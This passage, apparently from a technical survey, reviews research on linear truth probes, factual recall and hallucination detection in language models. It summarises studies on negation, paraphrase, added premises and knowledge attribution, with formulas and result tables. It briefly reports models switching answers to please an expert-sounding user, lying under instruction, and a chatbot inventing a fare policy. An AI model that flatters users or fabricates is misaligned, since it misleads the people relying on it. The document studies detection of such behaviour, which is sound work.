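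The second is a joint probe, trained on both forms and tested on new statements of each. If this works, one direction can separate true from false in both forms, but that doesn't prove that the model has a shared representation. Suppose truth changes only the first number of an activation in one form and only the second number in the other. The direction (1, 1) then works for both, even though the model represents truth differently in each. A harder test is to try the probe on a third form that was in neither training set.

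### Negation

Levinstein and Herrmann tested a classifier that Azaria and Mitchell had trained on affirmative statements (ones without "not"). The classifier failed on negated versions of those statements. They concluded that it had learned something that correlated with truth in the training data but not beyond it.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, offer a more specific explanation. They model the activation of a statement as the sum of three parts:

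a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P

Here μ is the average activation for that set of statements, τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The general truth direction, t_G, points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. Along the polarity-sensitive direction, t_P, true affirmative statements score higher than false ones, but true negated statements score lower than false ones.

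Under this model, a difference-of-means probe trained only on affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P. For negated statements, the step from false to true lies along t_G − t_P. Whether the probe works on them depends on the sign of

(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

The probe ranks negated statements correctly if t_G is longer than t_P, no better than chance if they are equally long, and in reverse if t_P is longer. For example, if t_G has length 1 and t_P has length 2, the difference between their squared lengths is 1 − 4 = −3, and the negative sign means the ranking is reversed.

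Bürger and colleagues fitted both directions at layer 12 of the chat version of LLaMA-3-8B, using affirmative and negated statements on five topics, and tested them on a sixth, holding out each topic in turn. The general direction had an AUROC close to 1 on both forms, while the polarity-sensitive direction had an AUROC close to 1 on affirmative statements and close to 0 on negated ones. They found the same structure in Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA-2 models. This supports the view that the early probes were at fault, since the models do contain a direction that works for both forms.

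Whether a probe's readings agree across negation also depends on the layer. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at all 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. From layer 4, probes trained on affirmative statements about cities classified such statements almost perfectly. At layers 4 to 10, they misclassified almost every negated statement, with an AUROC near 0. By the middle layers, they worked on both forms.

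Poulis and colleagues also measured how much of the truth-related variation each of Bürger and colleagues' two directions explained. At layer 7, the polarity-sensitive direction explained about 0.38 and the general one about 0.1. At layer 12, each explained about 0.33, and by layer 16 the general direction explained more. This fits the formula above. They conclude that the two-direction picture describes a transitional stage in the model's processing and would look different at another layer.

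Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, instead put the failure down to the model. They trained four kinds of probe on affirmative statements in eight Llama models and tested them on negated statements about the same six topics:

| Models | Topics passed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 |
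| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 |

The four kinds of probe performed about equally well in the stronger models, which suggests that the choice of probe wasn't the problem there. But Bao and colleagues counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a pass, so a probe barely better than guessing would qualify. They also tested only one layer per model, which was layer 12 or 13 for the smaller models. Poulis and colleagues found the two directions equally strong at about that depth in an 8-billion-parameter Llama, so some of the failures might have disappeared a few layers later.

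### Wording and unusual text

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) studied changes of wording in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, using the first of the two comparisons described above. They altered whole datasets and trained a new probe on each altered version, so the probes never had to generalize from one wording to another. The alterations included typos, stray punctuation, negation, translation into French and Spanish, and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. They tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

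To compare such different changes, they measured how unexpected each version was to the model, using perplexity:

PPL = exp[−(1/N) Σ log P(uᵢ | u₁ … uᵢ₋₁)]

N is the number of tokens and uᵢ is the i-th token. If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. High perplexity suggests that the text is unlike the training data. For the OLMo models, whose training data is public, the researchers confirmed that perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that data.

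In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, linear and non-linear probes both had an AUROC of at least 0.96 on simple true/false statements in their original form. Accuracy fell as perplexity rose, and it fell fastest when Haller and colleagues asked the model directly whether a statement was true (a standardised slope of −0.64, compared with −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the non-linear one). The non-linear probe's steepest fall, −1.76, was on MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects. Performance still fell when they kept only the MMLU questions the model had answered correctly. Larger Llama models were no steadier and may have been less steady.

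Since each probe was trained on the altered text, a poor choice of training wording can't explain these results. They are evidence that the activations carry less information about truth when the text is unusual. But many typos or a bad machine translation can also make a sentence hard to understand, and a person who misread it would also be worse at judging whether it is true. An everyday paraphrase like the one in the table is a much milder change, and the study provides less evidence about its effect.

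### Combining facts

Results are fairly good for statements joined by "and" or "or". Bürger and colleagues' general direction worked on both kinds, and on German translations, although its training data contained none of these. Bao and colleagues' probes, trained on single statements, also worked on both "and" and "or" statements in Llama-3.1-8B, but they scored lower on "or" than on "and" for animals, chemical symbols and Spanish words.

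Probes do worse on statements that require counting. Poulis and colleagues used statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." Probes were nearly perfect when the list had two cities, possibly because the model could check that both were in the country without counting. Performance dropped with three cities and changed little with longer lists. A probe trained on two-city lists had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city lists, while one trained on five-city lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore held information about the longer lists that the probe trained on two-city lists didn't detect.

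Sums gave a similar result. Probes did well on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, but a probe trained on sums with two operations had an AUROC below 0.65 on sums with three. The study did not record whether the model could solve these sums itself, so the probe may have done poorly because the model hadn't yet worked out the answer when the probe took its reading.

### Questions and instructions

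People mostly ask chatbots questions, so a probe trained on statements is useful only if it also works on question-and-answer text. Bao and colleagues tested this in Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU and on TriviaQA, for which they drew 20 answers per question from the model. Probes trained on statements carried over to both datasets, and on MMLU they generally did better than probes trained on MMLU itself. Adding five example questions with answers to the prompt helped, and it made almost no difference whether all five answers were right or three were wrong. The probes seem to have scored only the final answer, with the examples serving as context.

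They also used a probe to filter the TriviaQA answers. The probe accepted 80% of the answers, and 64% of those were correct, compared with about 55% of all the answers.

Asking a model to judge a statement can change the truth direction. Poulis and colleagues put "Is the following correct?" before each statement and "Answer:" after it, then compared the new probe directions with the old ones using cosine similarity (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones). For simple statements about cities, the old and new directions were nearly perpendicular. Probes trained on bare statements also lost much of their accuracy on the new prompts at some layers.

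Prompts that kept the question but dropped "Answer:" gave directions close to the originals, so the question alone did not cause the change. One likely reason for the change is that the model prepares its reply at the end of a prompt with "Answer:", where Marks and Tegmark's patching experiment also found the answer word. An unrelated opening sentence of the same length, followed by "Answer:", also shifted the directions, but by less. Testers comparing readings should keep the prompt format fixed, including its last few words.

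### Changing the subject

The layer at which a probe can read whether a statement is true can depend on the statement's subject. In Poulis and colleagues' main model, probes could read city facts in the early to middle layers but sums only much later, so a layer that works for cities may be too early for sums. At layer 25, a probe trained on one-step sums had an average AUROC of 0.96 on statements about cities. A probe trained on two-step sums transferred poorly until the prompt asked the model to judge correctness, which raised its average to 0.96 as well.

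In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) compared a wider range of subjects, mainly in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used about 1,200 statements each on definitions, empirical facts, logic and fiction, and 4,000 examples about ethics. A probe trained on any one of the five worked well on the others. For instance, a probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

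The fictional set pairs "Peter Pan can fly" with "Peter Pan cannot fly". Both are "neither" statements, with no real-world truth value, yet probes trained on real facts could distinguish the two statements in such pairs. A high truth score can therefore mean that a claim is correct within a story. But these stories are famous, and a correct claim about one is usually the more familiar text. The result doesn't show how a probe would score claims about a story the model had never encountered.

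The same probes failed on two sets of lies, with an AUROC of about 0.55. For the first set, the model answered a science or maths question, then answered it again after a user with expert credentials had suggested a different option. The researchers counted the new answer as a lie if the model switched to the user's option. For the second set, they prompted the model to pretend to be dishonest and counted true statements as lies because these broke the instruction. A probe that tracked only literal truth would score close to 0 on the second set, so these probes seem to have reliably tracked neither literal truth nor whether the model followed the instruction.

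Training a base model to chat may contribute to the first failure. Probes trained on definitions, facts, logic and fiction had an AUROC of 0.74 on the switched answers in the 70-billion-parameter base model and 0.62 in its chat version.

Ying and colleagues then trained a joint probe on all the sets, and it did about as well on each set as the best specialised probe. They infer that models have truth directions of varying generality, some shared by every subject and others specific to one. To look for the shared ones, they trained a probe on all the sets, removed its direction from the activations and trained again. After five rounds, they found further directions shared by smaller groups of subjects, including six shared by definitions, empirical facts and fiction.

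Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the joint probe may still be a blend of separate directions, as in the (1, 1) example. In a steering test on 1,024 factual questions in a smaller Llama model, steering along the subject-specific directions increased the model's preference for correct answers by an average of 0.05 units of log probability, while steering along the shared direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are small, and they provide no evidence that the model uses the shared direction to answer factual questions.

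Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes agree. Activations in their model have 8,192 numbers but vary substantially along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes can differ greatly along the rest without this affecting their scores. They therefore weighted the comparison by Σ, the covariance of the test activations:

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)]

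If only the first coordinate varies in the data, the probes (1, 10) and (1, −10) rank every statement identically. Their weighted similarity is 1, but their ordinary cosine similarity is −0.98. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted measure explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. The near-perpendicular directions that Poulis and colleagues found after adding an instruction are therefore weak evidence, on their own, that the instruction mattered. The loss of accuracy on the new prompts is better evidence.

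### Added premises

A sentence placed before a statement should change the statement's truth score only if it is relevant to whether the statement is true. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested this in two Llama-2 models and two versions of OLMo-7B. In one example, the question is when New York has its shortest period of daylight. The premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and the probe scores the answer "December" or "June". They also tested versions with the premises labelled "incorrect", replaced with unrelated facts or random letters, or left out.

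They call the change that relevant premises cause the premise effect, and they measure the effect of irrelevant text relative to it:

PE = p(answer with premises) − p(answer alone)

error = |p(answer with irrelevant text) − p(answer alone)| / |PE|

If real premises raise a score from 0.50 to 0.70 and random letters raise it to 0.60, the error is 0.5. A perfect probe would have an error of 0. These are the results for logistic regression, at the layer where each probe was most accurate:

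| Model | Premises in the probe's training data | Average score, supported answers | Average score, contradicted answers | Error, random letters | Error, unrelated facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | No | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Llama-2-7B | Yes | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-13B | No | 0.70 | 0.31 | 1.80 | 1.45 |
| Llama-2-13B | Yes | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.54 | 0.48 |

Without any premises, the average score was about 0.50. Relevant premises moved it in the right direction, even for probes trained without premises. But for those probes, random letters typically changed the score at least as much as relevant premises did. Training the probes with premises roughly halved the error in the smaller model and reduced it more in the larger one, but did not remove it.

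Consistency is harder to judge when a premise is labelled "incorrect", because two responses are reasonable. The model could accept the label and treat the premise as false, or it could ignore the label and rely on what it learned in training. In the later layers, the instruction-tuned version of OLMo tended to accept the label more than the base version did. A tester has to decide in advance which response counts as consistent.

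Schouten and colleagues also shifted the activations of the premises towards "false" in the 13-billion-parameter model. Scores for supported answers fell by up to about ten percentage points, and scores for contradicted answers rose. The position of a premise along the truth direction therefore affects how the model represents later claims.

Bao and colleagues tested whether probes trained on plain facts also work when the prompt supplies the knowledge. They reported that in Llama-3.1-8B the probes carried over to science questions with a supporting passage, yes/no questions about a passage, and news summaries. The science passages describe the real world, so a correct answer usually agrees with both the passage and the model's training. The true and false summaries came from different collections, and a difference in style could have helped the probe. The tests therefore don't establish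 that the probes detected whether answers matched the text.

### What a pass or a failure supports

As with the coherence standard, passing every check would not rule out a probe for widely accepted claims. Each result supports a narrower conclusion:

| Check | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | The score doesn't depend on the particular wordings tested. | Train a new probe on the reworded text. If it works, the old probe relied on wording. If it fails, the activations may hold less information about truth, or the model may have misread the text. |
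| Negation | The probe is doing more than detecting that two names go together. | Try later layers and add negated statements to the training set before concluding that the model is inconsistent. |
| Conjunction and disjunction | The score reflects the combined claim, at least for two parts. | Ask the model the same question. It may not have worked out the answer. |
| Question against statement | The probe can be used on both formats tested. | Don't compare scores across the formats. Train and calibrate a probe on the one that matters. |
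| Change of subject | The direction works for the subjects tested, and others need their own test. | Train a joint probe and test it on a subject outside its training set. Success there points to a shared direction that the first probe missed. |
| Added premise | A change after a relevant premise probably reflects its content. | Measure the change that unrelated text of the same length and format causes, and count only the excess as an effect of the premise. |

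## Telling recalled answers from fabricated ones

Checks on wording and negation test how a probe responds to a statement, but they don't show whether the model recalled the statement or made it up. Researchers call false or unsupported output a hallucination, which includes both invented answers and false answers that come from what the model learned. Probes can usually tell invented answers from correct ones, but they do much worse on learned falsehoods.

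### How a model recalls a fact

The standard account comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They studied how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by". The subject is "Beats Music", the relation is ownership and the answer is "Apple". They took about 1,200 sentences that each model completed correctly, and disabled parts of the computation to see which ones the answer depended on. They describe three steps:

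1. In the early layers, the model adds associations to the activation at the subject's last token.
2. Attention carries information about the relation to the last token of the sentence.
3. In the upper layers, attention from the last token to the subject extracts the associated answer that fits the relation.

Researchers converted the subject's activation into next-token probabilities, as the model does at its last layer, and listed the 50 most probable tokens to see what the activation contained. For "Iron Man", GPT-2's list included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the later layers, nearly half of the listed tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Switching off the small neural networks (MLPs) in ten consecutive early layers reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%. The associations therefore come mainly from the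 early MLPs.

To test the other two steps, Geva and colleagues blocked attention from the last token to chosen earlier tokens, over several neighbouring layers at a time. Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers cut the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words cut it by 35% to 45%, and did so at earlier layers, so their account places the relation before the subject.

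In 68% of GPT-2's sentences, at least one attention layer's update to the last token pointed to the answer more strongly than to any other token. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's activation, so attention had selected it from many other associations.

This account describes successful answers in two models, and even in those models, about a third of the sentences lacked the extraction step. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms the role of early MLPs in GPT-based models but finds that Qwen-based models concentrate factual associations more in attention, so a layer or component that is informative in one model family may be much less informative in another.

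### Correct answers without recall

A model can complete "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden" because it learned where she was born, or because her name sounds Swedish. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2025), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, use this example to argue that research on recall has mixed several processes together. They inspected 1,209 correct GPT-2 completions used in earlier studies and judged that 510 probably relied on shortcuts like the Swedish-sounding name, and that 365 concerned facts too obscure for the model to have memorised.

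Their method, PRISM, collects clearer examples for each model. It applies three tests to a prediction:

- **Type.** The prediction must be the right kind of thing, such as a place when the prompt asks for a birthplace.
- **Confidence.** It must be among the model's top three predictions for at least five paraphrases of the prompt.
- **Shortcuts.** The researchers look for words shared by the subject and the answer, names typical of one country, and prompts that favour the same answer for everyone. They also use Wikipedia page views to estimate whether the model has memorised the fact.

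A prediction of the right type that fails the confidence test counts as guesswork. Examples of shortcuts, called heuristics, come from prompts about invented people, about whom the model can't have memorised anything. Only confident predictions that one shortcut explains are kept. Exact recall requires a confident, correct prediction about a fact the model has probably memorised, with no shortcut present. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this gave 2,917 prompts for guesswork, 8,414 for heuristics and 5,481 for exact recall. These numbers don't show how often each process occurs in ordinary use, because the method selects clear cases and rewords the same facts many times. The 5,481 recall prompts cover only 580 facts.

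Exact recall depended on MLPs in the middle layers, in line with earlier research, while guesses and heuristics depended more on late MLPs at the last token. The names could explain part of this difference, since the heuristics set uses invented people and the recall set uses well-known subjects. Still, the results suggest that a model can reach a correct answer in more than one way. A probe trained on "correct" and "incorrect" answers will therefore have some lucky guesses among its correct examples.

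### Recognising a name

Because recall starts from the subject, a model's activations might show early on whether it has learned anything about that subject. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for such a signal in Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used sparse autoencoders, which approximate an activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned collection:

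x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b

Each direction d is called a feature, its coefficient a measures how active the feature is, and b is a constant. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty for using many features at once, so most coefficients are zero for any given token. Unlike a truth probe, a sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but researchers have to work out what each feature responds to.

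Ferrando and colleagues asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They then scored each feature:

separation = share of known names on which it is active − share of unknown names on which it is active

The features that best separated the names were in the middle layers, and some worked for all four subjects. One was active on "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and another on the altered names "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

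These features also affected whether the chat model answered. Ferrando and colleagues asked the smaller Gemma model 100 questions about unknown names. When they added the unknown-name direction to its activations, the model declined almost every question, and it also declined one about a famous basketball player. When they edited the weights so that no layer could write to that direction, refusals fell sharply. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly overall, but it led the model to invent facts about Wilson Brown, a made-up player. The added vectors were about twice as long as a typical activation, so the researchers also tested random features at the same strength for comparison. The effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model and in an 8-billion-parameter Llama.

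The features seem to act on the extraction step. Attention heads that extract facts normally attend more to a known name than to an unknown one. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced their attention even to known names.

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declines to answer by default, but features that activate on known names suppress that default. They suggest that many hallucinations occur when these features suppress it by mistake. On this account, a model could recognise a name and stop declining even though it has no answer to recall.

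This situation could be common, because models often know some facts about a subject but not others. Tamoyan, Dutta and Gurevych (2025), in *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models*, found that the smaller Gemma model had this partial knowledge for 1,865 of the 3,669 names in their dataset. They trained linear probes to predict, before the model answered, whether it would recall a particular fact. The probes' average AUROC was about 0.90 in both Gemma models. In the Pythia family, it was 0.55 for a model with 70 million parameters and about 0.85 for one with 12 billion.

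Their labels make this task easier than predicting whether an answer will be correct. They counted a fact as known if more of the correct answer's tokens ranked among the model's top 500 predictions than in the bottom 30% of its vocabulary, and as forgotten if more ranked in the bottom 30%. A token ranked 400th would count towards "known" even though the model would almost never produce it. Ferrando and colleagues instead tested actual answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model, leaving out refusals. A feature that was also active on phrases such as "remains under investigation" separated correct answers from errors with an AUROC of 0.73.

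### Errors that resemble recall

Some false answers come from associations the model learned. Barack Obama and Chicago often appear together in text, and that association could lead a model to the correct answer that he studied there or the wrong answer that he was born there. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, call the wrong answer an associated hallucination. If the model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and gives Portland as her birthplace, they call this an unassociated hallucination. This reference counts only the Portland answer as fabricated, because the Chicago error is recalled content that is false.

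Cheang and colleagues asked LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B for people's dates of birth and the names of their fathers, mothers and spouses. For each incorrect answer, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and compared the model's next-token probabilities before and after. If the answer depended on associations with the subject, the probabilities should change a lot.

They measured the change with the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If P is the original distribution, Q is the one after blocking and M is their average, then

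JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The sums run over all possible next tokens. The divergence is 0 if the distributions are identical, and it can't exceed 1 if the logarithms are to base 2. Suppose only two tokens are possible, and the model first gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If blocking changes these to 0.7 and 0.3, the divergence is about 0.01. If it reverses them to 0.2 and 0.8, the divergence is about 0.28.

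Cheang and colleagues set the threshold at the average divergence for correct answers. Errors above it counted as associated and the rest as unassociated:

| Answers | LLaMA-3-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3,506 | 3,354 |
| Associated errors | 1,406 | 1,284 |
| Unassociated errors | 7,381 | 7,655 |

Activations for associated errors were much like those for correct answers. At layer 25 of the Llama model, last-token activations had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2 within each of these groups, compared with about 0.5 among unassociated errors. This is probably because, in unassociated errors, little information about the person had reached the last token, so the activations mostly reflected prompt wording that many questions shared.

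The researchers then trained detectors to tell correct answers from each kind of error, using 1,000 examples of each class for training and 200 for testing. Three of the detectors were probes on the model's internals. The other two used only the probability of the answer or the subject's Wikipedia page views. These are the AUROCs:

| What the detector uses | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
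|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject's activation | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Last token's activation | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Answer probability | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Checking whether an answer stays the same when regenerated had a similar weakness. With five samples per question, consistency separated unassociated errors from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.84 in the Llama model, but only 0.62 for associated errors. A model tends to repeat a learned falsehood across samples, just as it repeats a learned fact.

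Cheang and colleagues also fine-tuned two copies of the Llama model to refuse questions it had answered wrongly. The first copy learned to refuse questions that had led to unassociated errors, and the second learned to refuse those that had led to associated errors. Both were also trained on correct answers they were meant to keep. On new questions, the first copy refused 82% of those with unassociated errors, while the second refused only 33% of those with associated errors. The first copy also refused questions with associated errors about as often as questions the original model had answered correctly (28% and 29.5%).

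### What a single score hides

The Llama model made 8,787 errors, of which 1,406 (16%) were associated and 7,381 were unassociated. The associated share depends heavily on how well known the subjects are. In the lowest third of the popularity scale, 5% of answers were correct, 1% were associated errors and 94% were unassociated errors.

In the most popular of the three groups, the figures were 52%, 14% and 34%, so associated errors made up 14 of every 48 errors, or 29%.

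A score that pools both kinds of error can hide this difference. For a fixed detector, the pooled AUROC is the average of its AUROCs for the two kinds, weighted by their shares of the errors. With the Llama last-token scores, this gives

0.16 × 0.69 + 0.84 × 0.93 ≈ 0.89

For the most popular subjects, the same calculation gives 0.86. Both figures look good, even though the detector does poorly on the errors that most resemble correct answers. The calculation is only illustrative, because the two scores come from separately trained probes. When Cheang and colleagues trained and tested on a mixture of errors, detection of unassociated errors also got worse.

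At one cut-off, a detector caught 87% of unassociated errors and passed 93% of correct answers. Suppose it also passes 93% of associated errors, and someone asks the model 100 questions about popular subjects. About 48 correct answers, 13 associated errors and 5 unassociated errors would get through. More than a quarter of the answers that passed would be wrong, and most of those would be associated errors.

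The choice of test questions can raise a score in a similar way. In *HARP*, Hu, Tu and colleagues (2025) report an AUROC of about 0.93 on TriviaQA for a Qwen and a Llama model. Their detector uses the roughly 5% of directions in an activation that have the least effect on the next token. They generated ten answers to each question and counted it as known if at least one was right. They trained the detector on three quarters of the known questions, then tested it on the remaining quarter and all the unknown questions.

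Suppose 600 of 1,000 questions are known. The test would then contain 150 known questions and 400 unknown ones, so 73% of it would be questions the model had never answered correctly. A detector could score well by recognising unknown questions, even if it couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones on known questions. Separate scores for known and unknown questions would show how much of the 0.93 comes from this.

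### How far the labels decide the result

Cheang and colleagues sorted errors by the effect of blocking attention to the subject, then reported that attention to the subject matters more for associated errors. They acknowledge that this part of the result follows from the sorting, but reply that two other interventions provide independent support. Corrupting the activations of the subject or the last token also changed the output much more for correct answers and associated errors than for unassociated ones.

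The reply is only partly convincing. Information about the subject has to pass through attention to reach the last token, so if blocking that attention changes an answer, corrupting the activations at its source will probably change it too. The last-token intervention is less closely tied to the labels, but confidence could affect both measures, since a distribution concentrated on one answer can change more. The link with popularity is better evidence because the labelling did not use page views. Associated errors were far more common for well-known people, about whom the model had probably learned more.

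Another problem is that the threshold is an average over correct answers, so some of them must fall below it unless they all have the same divergence. If the threshold were 0.30, a correct answer with a divergence of 0.20 would stay in the correct group, while an error with the same divergence would count as unassociated. The associated group therefore contains only errors that depend on the subject more than the average correct answer does. A lower threshold would raise the 16% share and might change the detection scores.

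A large divergence also doesn't prove that the model learned a false association. Blocking attention hides the person's name as well as any information the model has stored about them. As with the Swedish-sounding name, a model could guess the father's name from the form of an unfamiliar name. A birth date with the right year and the wrong day would also count as an error, though it could come from partly successful recall.

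The labels select associated errors that depend strongly on the subject, which removes much of the difference in recall between those errors and correct answers. This doesn't fully explain why the probes detected them poorly, because the probes could still have used a strong, easily read signal of truth if the activations contained one. The probes' best AUROC was 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.66 to 0.72), so they found some signal but not much.

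A better probe might find more information about truth in the activations. The last-token probe used only the final layer, and other studies often find truth easier to read from the middle layers. A thousand examples per class is also a small training set for activations with thousands of dimensions. The study supports the claim that common detectors mainly pick up recall, but it is weaker evidence that the activations contain little information about truth.

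### Correctness on realistic answers

Azaria and Mitchell argued in 2023 that a model has some internal representation of whether a sentence is true. Their probe, a small neural network, classified statements about cities, animals, companies and other subjects as true or false from the activation at the last token. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, repeated the experiment and got almost the same results. At the middle layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the probe's average accuracy on a subject left out of its training was 0.83 in both studies.

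Servedio and colleagues doubted that the test was realistic. Azaria and Mitchell had made most of their false statements by swapping in random values, which produced sentences such as "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model would rarely write such a sentence, so a probe that rejects it might still miss the errors a model does make. On 245 sentences that another model, OPT, had generated, the original probe's best accuracy was only 0.64 at the standard cut-off, although its AUROC reached 0.76.

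Servedio and colleagues made the false statements more plausible. They used the model's perplexity to choose false values about as likely as the true one and to drop facts whose true version was unlikely. At the middle layer of LLaMA-2, probes had an average accuracy of 0.74 on the new statements when trained on the original ones and 0.77 when trained on the new ones, so they detected more than implausible wording.

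They then tested the probes on answers the models had produced. They asked each TriviaQA question ten times, had GPT-4o mini mark the answers, and kept only questions the model got right about half the time. The probes, now trained on such answers, averaged only 0.55 to 0.59 accuracy, depending on the model and layer. Adjusting the cut-off didn't help much, and two other question sets gave similar results.

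This test improves on the one in *HARP* because each question has both right and wrong answers, so a probe can't succeed just by recognising which questions are hard. But it covers only questions on which the model is inconsistent, where any internal signal of correctness is likely to be weakest. The low accuracy therefore doesn't show that a probe would fail on facts the model reliably recalls. Both models are also old and fairly small.

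Orgad and colleagues (2024) took a position between these two. According to Servedio and colleagues, Orgad's group found that activations for question-and-answer pairs encode correctness, but that the signals don't carry over well from one kind of task to another. If so, a detector trained on trivia would need to be tested on medical or legal answers before anyone relied on it for them.

### Detection in long answers

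Most of these experiments use one short answer per question, whereas a chatbot's reply can contain dozens of names, dates and citations, only some of them invented. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) describes probes that score individual tokens as the model produces them. The probes are trained to predict annotations that label names and other specific items in long texts as supported or hallucinated. In a legal text, for example, these items include a person's name and a phone model.

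The researchers applied the method to models with up to 70 billion parameters, far larger than those in Cheang and colleagues' study. On long factual answers and health questions, linear probes did much better than methods based on the model's uncertainty. Probes that also adjusted the model with a small set of extra weights did better still. Although the probes were trained only on names and similar items, they also detected wrong answers in mathematical reasoning, so they were probably not just recognising unfamiliar names.

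Labelling is harder in long text because an item can be difficult to separate from the claim around it. As the annotated legal example shows, a real person and a real court can appear together in a ruling that never took place. The labels also record only whether an item is supported, not whether an error is associated or unassociated. A probe could therefore get a high overall score mostly by detecting invented items, while missing familiar names attached to the wrong facts.

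## Telling knowledge in the weights from information in the text

A chatbot can also draw on the text it is given, so it can answer correctly without recalling the fact, or wrongly without making anything up. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026) begins with a real case in which Air Canada's chatbot told a customer about a bereavement fare rule that didn't exist, and the airline later had to pay. If the airline had known that the answer didn't come from its own policies, it could have checked the answer against them.

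Attribution means working out which source an answer depended on. An attribution probe predicts the source from the model's activations, usually by choosing between two labels, "weights" and "text". Its training examples need labels, but nobody can look up where a model's answer came from, so researchers write prompts in which the source is clear. Each way of doing this leaves some cases out.

### Labels from contradiction

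One approach is to contradict what the model has learned. In *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) gave models prompts such as "Goodreads is owned by Microsoft. Goodreads is owned by". If the model wrote "Microsoft", they labelled the answer as coming from the text. If it wrote "Amazon", the answer it gave without the false statement, they labelled it as coming from the weights. They discarded all other answers.

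The researchers took their facts from ParaRel and tested four models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters. They counted whatever a model answered without supporting text as its stored knowledge, even if it was wrong. They dropped facts whose answer resembles the subject, such as Croatia's official language being Croatian. For each remaining fact, they chose three false answers that the model rated as very unlikely, so a model that gave one of them had almost certainly taken it from the prompt. The models mostly gave the false answer stated in the prompt. After the researchers balanced the number of answers from stored knowledge and from the prompt, about 2,000 prompts remained per model.

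The probes were linear, and the researchers tested each one on a group of relations that was not in its training data. The best probe reached 87% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, using layer 15 of a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters at the last token of the relation ("is owned by"). Probes on the first token of the prompt stayed at about 50%, as they should, because the false statement isn't complete at that point. Accuracy also varied with which examples the researchers dropped to balance the classes, with a standard deviation of up to 11 points in some cases.

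Models kept to their stored answer more often when the subject was common in training text, so the probes may partly detect how familiar the subject is. The first-token control doesn't rule this out, because a name like "Harney County" isn't complete at its first token.

Training a probe on text that contradicts the model's knowledge also leaves out most ordinary prompts, in which the text agrees with that knowledge or is unrelated to it. Brink and colleagues object that such a probe may learn how the model resolves a conflict instead of where its answer came from.

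The discarded answers matter most for detecting fabrication. Llama3-8B first answered that the writer Lisa Appignanesi is a citizen of the UK, but after reading that she is a citizen of Finland, it answered France. An answer that matches neither the text nor the model's earlier answer could well be made up, but the probe's training data includes no such answers. Not all the discarded answers are made up, however. One gave "Burns" as the capital of Harney County, which is the real county seat, but it was discarded because the model's earlier answer was "Oregon".

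### Labels from withholding the answer

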